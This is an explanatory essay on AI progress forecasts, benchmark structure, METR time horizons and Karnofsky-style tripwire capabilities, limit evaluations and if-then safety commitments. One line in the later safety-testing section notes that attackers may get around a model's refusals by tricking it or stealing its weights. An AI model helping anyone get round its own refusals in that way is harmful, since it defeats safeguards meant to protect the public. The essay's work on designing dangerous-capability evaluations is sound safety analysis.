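Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the median date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date by which machines could take over every occupation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences than the 2022 survey, but researchers from the original two conferences gave similar answers, so the change in sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

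Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. On average, forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier, though 11 moved later. Researchers therefore can't have reached 2047 just by adding up their forecasts for separate milestones. A likely explanation is that ChatGPT could do many things nobody had built it for, which is better evidence of broad ability than a win at one game. But the survey didn't ask people why they had changed their minds, and the open letters and political attention to AI in 2023 may also have influenced them.

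Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer surveys, even though the forecast date for machines doing every task had moved earlier. Some of the later dates were unavoidable because the surveys kept asking about old tasks whether or not machines had already done them. If respondents in 2016 expected a task to be done by 2019, respondents in 2022 could only give a later date.

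### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The 2023 survey also asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem without further human input, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved such a problem. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result less than three years after the survey.

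A more recent set of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. It runs a regular survey described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel's members include 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The second round ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and included a question on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one (LEAP, 2025).

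The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of experts put it at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports medians for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. OpenAI's announcement came less than a year after the round closed.

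Yet the forecast for 2030 could still prove technically correct, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute agrees. The institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require publication in an approved outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute has not awarded the prize and, according to MathWorld, still labels the problem "Active". For the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem it has recognised as solved, the process took seven years from publication.

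Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He took the possibility of a solution more seriously than most of the panel, but he had read the prize rules and all but ruled out 2027 because of the two-year wait. If the institute recognises the solution by 2030, his 40% will earn a Brier score of 0.36, much better than the 0.64 for a forecast of 20%. If recognition comes later, he will score 0.16 and the lower forecast will score a better 0.04, even if a solution was found by 2030 and the committee was slow to recognise it.

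The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The date was nearly right, although a different company solved it. Mayland wondered whether other panelists had missed the remark or had given more weight to the prize rules. They also had good reason to discount it, since Hassabis was talking about his own company and Herbert Simon had been just as confident about chess in 1957.

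The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 began to look too low even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May. It asked about AI's *time horizon*, the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the longest time horizon at the start of the round was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round closed, the research organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks.

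### Wording and judgment

Small changes in a question can move these forecasts by decades. In 2023, half of the respondents were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half were asked a logically equivalent question, the probability of its arrival by fixed dates, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. In 2016, people who named a year gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, but those asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%.

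The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. In all three surveys that asked about both, the forecast date for machines being able to do all occupations was more than 60 years after the date for all tasks. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

The same survey answers can produce different forecast dates. Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey gave an even chance of a machine-written bestseller by 2049. Zhang and colleagues later reported the 2016 date as 2059, probably because they combined the individual forecasts differently. In their own 2019 survey, the date was 2034. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, so part of the drop to 2034 may not reflect changed opinions.

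Deciding what has happened also takes judgment. Levermore accepted that in February 2023 AI could answer open-ended questions better than experts, but not that it could write a good school essay. Another judge might easily have decided the reverse. His own 90% range for the number of completed tasks was 7 to 15. If a task with a 10% forecast is changed from "not done" to "done", the experts' score worsens by 0.025. Two such changes would move it from 0.21 to about 0.26, which is worse than the score for answering 50% to everything.

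### From near tasks to distant ones

Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over several decades. One reason to doubt it here is that the experts came so close to the right total of completed tasks because surprises in text made up for disappointments in robotics. High-level machine intelligence, however, requires every task, so its date depends on the slowest ones. Suppose forecasters expect ten tasks to take 10 years each, but five take 5 years and the other five take 15. The forecasters are right on average, but machines can't do all ten tasks until five years later than they expected.

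The panel's 2026 forecasts partly avoid this problem by leaving out physical work. In them, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

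This target seems easier than the one in the 2023 survey, since it requires no robots and allows some tasks to remain undone. But the experts' date for it is three years later than the one AI researchers gave in 2023 for machines outperforming people at everything, including laundry. The two groups answered different questions, and the panel's date depends on when its members will agree, but the mismatch is a good reason not to read much into a few years' difference between such forecasts.

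## What a general-purpose model's success says about other tasks

Deep Blue could only play chess, so people who saw it win had to guess what the win implied about other tasks. With a general-purpose model, they can often check. If a model does very well at mathematics and someone wants to know whether it can also do accounting, they can test it on accounting instead of assuming that mathematics requires broad ability. They still have to guess about tasks that nobody has tried, tasks that are slow or expensive to score, and models that don't exist yet. Those guesses are better if models that do well on one task also tend to do well on others.

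### One number from many scores

Researchers study this with *factor analysis*, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. They start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single hidden quantity, or *factor*, can summarize much of the table. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

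If every pair of *n* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, then

share of variation in the first component = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. If every pair were correlated that strongly, a single common factor would account for about 75% of the variation in models' rankings, compared with 6% if the benchmarks were unrelated. Subject matter made little difference. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

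Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie models' test results. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension explained the most variation, at 33%, and was stronger in larger models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) attributed 65.6% of the variation on 12 tests to one general factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) needed only a few components to describe the performance of 77 models. The first was roughly an average of every test, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third reflected programming. *A Neuropsychologically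 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

*ADELE technical blog* explains such disagreements largely by the changing set of models that researchers test. Correlations among people also depend on who is tested. For example, children aged 5 to 15 with bigger feet know more words because they are older, but foot size and vocabulary are almost unrelated among adults. Epoch AI likewise warns that correlations are higher on benchmarks that cover many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only benchmarks created since 2023, and the first component captured about half the variation.

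A *capability index* turns this common ranking into one number for a model's overall ability. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. A plain average would not work, because models take different tests and the old tests are too easy to separate new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is:

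predicted score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 100% and equals 50% when capability matches difficulty. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty would score 88%, and a model one unit below it would score 12%. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairs. That was enough to compare even models with no benchmark in common, because overlapping results on other benchmarks linked them indirectly.

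The resulting number also predicted something outside the benchmarks, the time horizons that METR measures on long software tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted this rule:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The rule gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for rules based on a single benchmark. Many results are therefore usually a better guide to a model's performance on a new task than one result, even a famous one.

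### Why the scores go together

Epoch AI's second component was much weaker than the first and barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating software but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

The essay offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs results on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Both worlds produce similar benchmark scores. They differ on tasks that no developer has worked on, where models should improve only in the deep world. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's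 work on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

Newer models show the same kind of specialisation, to a modest degree. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. Models gained 20 points on the same scale between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025, so the three-point gap in software engineering is perhaps two months of progress.

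The gaps are much larger in areas that have received less attention or suit the models less well. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, closing that gap takes about two years. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

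The general factor is therefore a good guide for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks cover, which are mostly text, code and reasoning. We can't tell from benchmark scores how well it applies to other tasks.

### Olympiad medals and open problems

In 2024 Google DeepMind used two special-purpose systems, AlphaProof and a geometry program, to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. OpenAI used an experimental general-purpose reasoning model. Google DeepMind used a version of the general-purpose model Gemini that had extra training on mathematical solutions and was given some advice on olympiad problems.

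AlphaProof's silver medal was no evidence of skill at writing or accounting, which the system could not attempt. The 2025 results came from the kind of model that could also translate, program and answer medical questions, so they were better evidence that mathematical skill could coexist with other skills. But the models had those other skills before they could win a medal, which suggests that the medal didn't predict them.

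The results of 2026 went far beyond school competitions. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. That is about 100 years of continuous work for a single agent. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

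Mathematical proofs are well suited to so many agents because a computer can check them. Suppose each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of success and the attempts are independent. Ten thousand attempts will almost certainly include a success, and a proof checker will find it. If people had to read every attempt, the 9,990 or so failures would make the method impractical. A system can therefore prove a great theorem even if each agent almost always fails.

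Credit for the Navier–Stokes method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If people supplied the approach, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can judge which ideas to pursue, but still very strong evidence that it can carry one out.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public, is a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that Ho and colleagues had placed among the hardest benchmarks less than a year before. OpenAI says Astra has also helped to solve long-standing open problems. It also fills in tax forms, updates customer records and organises calendars. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of this kind of computer work, it scored 72.6%, taking about 40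 minutes per task.

### Paid freelance work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a more realistic test of what models can do for an employer or client. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as designs, animations, architectural plans and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. People then compare the result with the freelancer's version, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

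In October 2025, three months after the gold medals, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21%.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 99.9% |
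| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks in ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | Match a freelancer's finished work | About 21% |

Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, so the table doesn't prove that Astra is five times better at mathematics than at freelance work. A comparison with people is more informative, because professionals completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, while very few people could solve even one Tier 4 problem. Most people would expect a person with Astra's mathematical results to manage a typical office job, but that expectation would often be wrong for Astra.

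*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models tested, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

Still, the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so the first result didn't prove that AI was far from doing paid work. Models improved quickly even though freelance projects are hard to check automatically and many depend on images or sound. Either abilities carried over from other tasks, or the companies trained their models directly for this kind of work. We can't tell which from the score, which also doesn't measure work that depends on talking to a client or working in a team.

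### Longer tasks and the problem of judgment

METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to its results. The curve shows the model's chance of success falling as tasks take people longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

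METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times if they doubled every seven months.

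The growth rate is more trustworthy than the current level. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, because having experts spend weeks on a test is expensive. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

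METR also added tasks that depend on judgment, including designing new AI evaluations for METR's research and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. The best recent models, such as Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So the models are improving at this, but METR has too few such tasks to say how fast.

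Tests of individual models show the same division. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) found that the later Mythos 5.2 was substantially better at tasks with checkable results. Much of the evidence came from a contest to train a small language model quickly, which is scored by time. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

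One reason for the division is that reinforcement learning works best with exact, fast feedback. A wrong line of code fails a test within seconds, but a poor choice of research direction may not show for months, and people may still disagree about whether it was poor. This also makes judgment harder to measure, so some of the apparent weakness could come from the tests. But METR's evaluation designers judged whether they could use the result in their own work, which is the standard that matters for a research assistant.

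### Horizons in everyday research

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures on tasks that its own researchers hand to agents. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. That rate is a poor guide to two specific kinds of task, since agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

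Naam (2026) uses these data and similar data from Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Faisal gives his estimates of the 80% time horizon as nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the capability index and METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer.

On messy work, though, the 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose a model succeeds at half of 40-hour tasks and 80% of 8-hour tasks on a clean benchmark. Suppose also that 19% of the jobs people give it fail whatever their length, because the request is vague or the model lacks access to a file. With the type of curve METR uses, its 80% horizon drops from 8 hours to about 15 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops from 40 hours to about 23 hours.

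So a fairly small share of hopeless requests could produce almost all of Naam's gap. It would not explain OpenAI's other figure, because this imaginary model would still finish about 73% of three-hour tasks, while OpenAI reported only 46% for tasks of two to four hours. Naam seems right that real research is considerably harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length, but "33 times" probably exaggerates the difference.

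### General progress or slow adoption

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, treats a strong result on one kind of task as important evidence. In January 2026, she expected the longest 50% horizon on software tasks to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She did not take that estimate literally, because the uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours, but she concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

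By November, Cotra and others were also relying on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather keep than its best human researchers.

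This argument requires models to become good enough at AI research to build better models, which could then learn the other tasks. Skill at programming doesn't have to carry over to law or nursing. A narrow ability could therefore lead to broad ability even in Epoch AI's contingent world, where each skill needs separate work, because the machines would do that work.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that reaching some level of capability will have sudden effects. Better models speed up invention, but the product development, training and reorganisation that have to follow still take time.

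They therefore look at what people use AI for, how much of their working time it affects, and whether firms have reorganised around it. A high benchmark score is at best an early sign of those things. They also want better tests of open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

Their case is strongest for hospitals, courts and large companies, where mistakes have serious consequences and changing the workflow takes years. It is weaker for freelance work, because a client can accept a good file from a machine without reorganising anything. If checking a piece of work costs a tenth of a freelancer's fee and running the model costs almost nothing, a client who tries the model first loses an average of 7.5% of the fee at a 2.5% success rate, but saves about 31% at a 41.3% success rate. In this example,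 trying the model first saves money once the success rate passes 10%, so a gradual improvement in ability can abruptly change the sensible choice.

AI laboratories can also adopt new models quickly, since a company can use its own model before anyone else has it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and OpenAI did not expect overall progress to speed up as much as coding and experiments had.

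The disagreement about AI research thus depends heavily on how good the models' research judgment becomes. If models soon design evaluations that METR's staff want to use, that will be much better evidence for rapid acceleration than another doubling of the time horizon. If horizons reach months while the models still choose poor research directions, human judgment will limit the pace of research, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account will fit even the laboratories where adoption is easiest.

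## Choosing a tripwire task

Some AI companies have promised to strengthen their safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains the general form of these promises. A company making an *if-then commitment* promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay releasing or developing the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to publish such commitments.

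Capability X is the *tripwire capability*, and a *tripwire task* is the concrete test that decides whether a model has it. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is giving advice so good that someone with a college education but no special expertise would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. As an illustration, he suggests a budget of $50,000, six months of work and a chance of success above 10%. A company with such a model would have to keep determined users from getting this advice and stop terrorists from stealing the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained network. If it couldn't do both, it should not release the model or even store it.

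People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same tripwire commitment, because those who expect danger soon also expect it to trigger the safeguards soon, while those who doubt it expect to pay for little more than testing.

A tripwire fails if it comes too late to act on, whereas the Turing test came late and was still interesting as a milestone. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, notes that protecting against weapons and hacking risks may take significant resources and lead time. A false alarm also does harm, because the company pays for safeguards it doesn't need and delays a useful product, and a miss means a dangerous model goes out without protection.

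Suppose the safeguards and the delay cost $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. Acting is worthwhile on average if the catastrophe would otherwise have more than a 1% chance. A well-placed tripwire may therefore give mostly false alarms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) likewise recommends a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

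### Five criteria and six candidates

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria for choosing a tripwire capability:

- There is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm.
- Reducing the risk could be difficult. If cheap safeguards are enough, a company can simply adopt them now.
- Without those safeguards, the damage could be very large. He looks for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
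- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a very demanding test.
- The capability might appear fairly soon.

The third criterion excludes many worrying abilities, because it counts only the damage that remains after people have reacted. A model that was very good at fraud might do a lot of harm at first, but banks would then improve their fraud detection, perhaps with the same model.

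Karnofsky suggests six capabilities that might meet all five criteria, each with a demanding test.

| Tripwire capability | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Helping a non-expert make and release a basic chemical or biological weapon | Non-experts attempt similar but harmless laboratory tasks, with and without the model |
| Raising mid-level state weapons programmes to the standard of a top team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally take top experts |
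| Raising a mid-level state's hacking to the standard of the best intelligence services | Hackers of mid-level skill attempt very difficult attacks on partners who have agreed to them |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Security researchers use the model, and testers measure how many more flaws they find |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | Experiments compare the cost of changing one vote with and without AI |
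| Automating AI research or greatly accelerating it | The model attempts the work of AI researchers, while developers watch for faster progress |

The Nth Country Experiment is a precedent for the second test. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information, to find out how easily other countries could do the same.

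Karnofsky calls the list a sketch and says the damage estimates behind it are informal. He thinks the case for very high damage is weaker for the two hacking capabilities than for some others on the list. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost about $10 billion, while a pandemic can cost trillions.

### Limit evaluations

Karnofsky uses the term *limit evaluation*, or "limit eval", for the hardest test of a tripwire capability that a company could in principle run and use for its decisions. When he wrote, most of the tests that companies ran were far easier, such as answering questions about biology.

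An easy test can still be useful if any model with the dangerous capability would almost certainly pass it. A model that fails then very probably lacks the capability, but one that passes may still be a long way from having it, just as a student can pass a biology exam without being good at laboratory work.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A model with the capability would pass a biology quiz 99% of the time, and a model without it would pass 70% of the time. Failing the quiz lowers the chance from 10% to about 0.4%, but passing raises it only to about 14%. As models improve, nearly all of them pass, dangerous or not, so the quiz no longer provides reassurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that further testing would show their models had crossed a threshold.

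Passing a limit evaluation is much stronger evidence, though it isn't proof, because success in a controlled trial doesn't show that the model would increase the danger in the real world, where an attacker has to obtain materials and avoid the police. But there is no harder practical test to run. Karnofsky argues that the company should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. This seems right when a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm.

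A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers drew out its full ability. GPT-4.5, for example, passed the Turing test only after researchers changed its prompt. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies' safety policies, therefore requires that a task be "robustly" beyond the model. Testers have to try further training, better prompts, extra tools and teams of several copies of the model before concluding that it can't do the task. In the example above, if poor testing made a dangerous model fail the quiz one time in five, a failure would leave about a 7% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 0.4%.

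Limit evaluations are also slow and expensive. Suppose a company wants to show that non-experts using its model have less than a 10% chance of success. If the true chance were 10%, a group of 29 volunteers would have just under a 5% chance of all failing. The company therefore needs at least 29 volunteers to meet a 5% threshold, even if none succeed. At $50,000 each, they would cost about $1.5 million, not including a comparison group working without the model. If the trial takes six months and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons will roughly triple during the trial.

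Companies will therefore mostly rely on tests that are easier to run, which they can design around the limit evaluation. Karnofsky describes one way to do this before any dangerous model exists. A human expert plays the AI, advising volunteers by text message as they attempt a harmless version of the task. The transcripts show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and testers can use these findings to write quick questions for a model. The trial might also show that remote advice hardly helps, which would cast doubt on the whole account of the danger.

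### Six design rules

Each of the six assumptions behind milestone tasks gives a rule for designing a tripwire task.

| Assumption | Design rule |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Look for a shortcut to the task, and for a way to do the harm without it |
| Realism | Test under the conditions in which people would misuse the model |
| Reach | Repeat the test when models or methods change |
| Timing | Place the warning early enough to build the safeguards |
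| Impact | Check that the task is the real bottleneck to the harm |
| Dependability | Require repeated success, at the rate an attacker would need |

Karnofsky's laboratory trial with non-experts does fairly well on the first rule. A model might pass a biology quiz by remembering the answers, but a shortcut is harder to find when a volunteer has to do the physical work. Before a company adopts a tripwire task, someone should ask whether a smart graduate student could beat it, as one did with the Winograd Schema Challenge.

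The greater worry is that a model could help someone cause the harm without being able to do the tripwire task. For example, it might give beginners little help, because they struggle with basic laboratory skills, but be very useful to a trained biologist. The trial would then fail to detect a growing danger. Karnofsky's second capability partly covers this gap, and he notes that specialised biological design tools may need their own tripwires.

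The trial is also more realistic than a quiz. A Frontier Model Forum report describes trials in which novices simulate a core sequence of steps with or without a model, so that testers can measure how much the model raises their success rate. However, volunteers may not try as hard as a real attacker. If the model refuses to help, they will fail even though it has the knowledge, while an attacker may get around the refusals by tricking the model or stealing its weights. Testers who want to measure the capability should use a version that doesn't refuse, and test the refusals separately.

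Results for one model may not apply to the next. METR's template calls for repeating the full evaluation whenever *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better training methods) has grown fourfold. It also calls for repeating it at least every six months, because better tools and prompts can give a model new abilities after its main training.

The rule about reach also applies when one tripwire is used to detect several dangers. Karnofsky expects skill at AI research to be an early sign of research ability in other fields, partly because companies train models for it and experiments give quick feedback. But those advantages might make it a poor guide to fields that lack them. METR found much shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. A company that uses one ability as a proxy for others should therefore sometimes test the others directly.

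Advice may not be the bottleneck for an attacker. Karnofsky points out that tight controls on DNA synthesis and other key supplies might stop even a well-advised one. The laboratory trial would not test these controls if the organisers supplied everything the volunteers needed. For software flaws, he doubts that discovery alone is a major risk, since developers can use the same model to find and repair them. The danger comes when models find flaws faster than people can fix them. A better tripwire task might therefore count the serious flaws that remain open after a month rather than all the flaws a model finds.

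An attacker can make use of a model that fails too often to run a laundry robot. If advising a volunteer takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole attempt succeeds about 12% of the time. That would be useless in a product, but it is above Karnofsky's illustrative 10%. The required rate is even lower when attackers can recognise success and easily try again. A model that breaks into a system once in 1,000 attempts could be very dangerous, because a program can make the attempts and check the results. Testers need repeated trials to estimate the success rate, and they should consider what an attacker could do with a low rate before treating it as a sign of safety.

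### How early the warning must come

If ability grows by steady doublings, a company can calculate where to put the warning:

warning level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose time horizons double every 3.6 months and the safeguards take nine months to build. Nine months is 2.5 doublings, and 2^2.5 is about 5.7, so the warning has to come at roughly one sixth of the dangerous level. If a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, the company has to start building the safeguards when models reach about 28 hours.

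The lead time also includes any delay in noticing that a model has reached the warning level. If a company tests every six months, it may find out almost six months late. The table shows how many times lower the warning level has to be than the dangerous level.

| Doubling time | 9 months to build safeguards | Up to 6 months' delay, then 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 3.6 months | 5.7 | 18 |
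| 1.8 months | 32 | About 320 |

Testing more often is probably the easiest way to gain time. With monthly tests and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the warning level only has to be about one-seventh of the dangerous level, instead of one-eighteenth.

The calculation assumes steady growth, which has not been the case. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that since early 2026, OpenAI's models have been getting better at predicting text about seven times faster than before. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 to 1.8 months just as the alarm went off, a company that had planned for nine months would have four and a half. Progress can also come in jumps. One forecaster's analysis of Anthropic's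 Mythos Preview is titled *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, and a jump of that size would use up most of a nine-month margin.

It also assumes a scale on which "one sixth" is meaningful. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability has no scale with equal steps. A time horizon can double because it is measured in hours, but a model with a 28-hour horizon isn't one sixth as capable as one with a 160-hour horizon in any other sense. On a four-option multiple-choice quiz, one sixth of a 90% score would be 15%, which is worse than guessing. For a test like that, it makes more sense to use the rate at which earlier models improved to estimate what models would score nine months before they became dangerous.

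Someone also has to know which level is dangerous. If the true level is half of what the company assumed, the company loses one doubling time, or 3.6 months, of warning. For biological weapons, nobody knows which time horizon to use, or whether a time horizon is the right measure. The company must also start work as soon as the warning comes and finish on schedule. Even then, it has protected only its own models. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful competitor is close to building something more capable.

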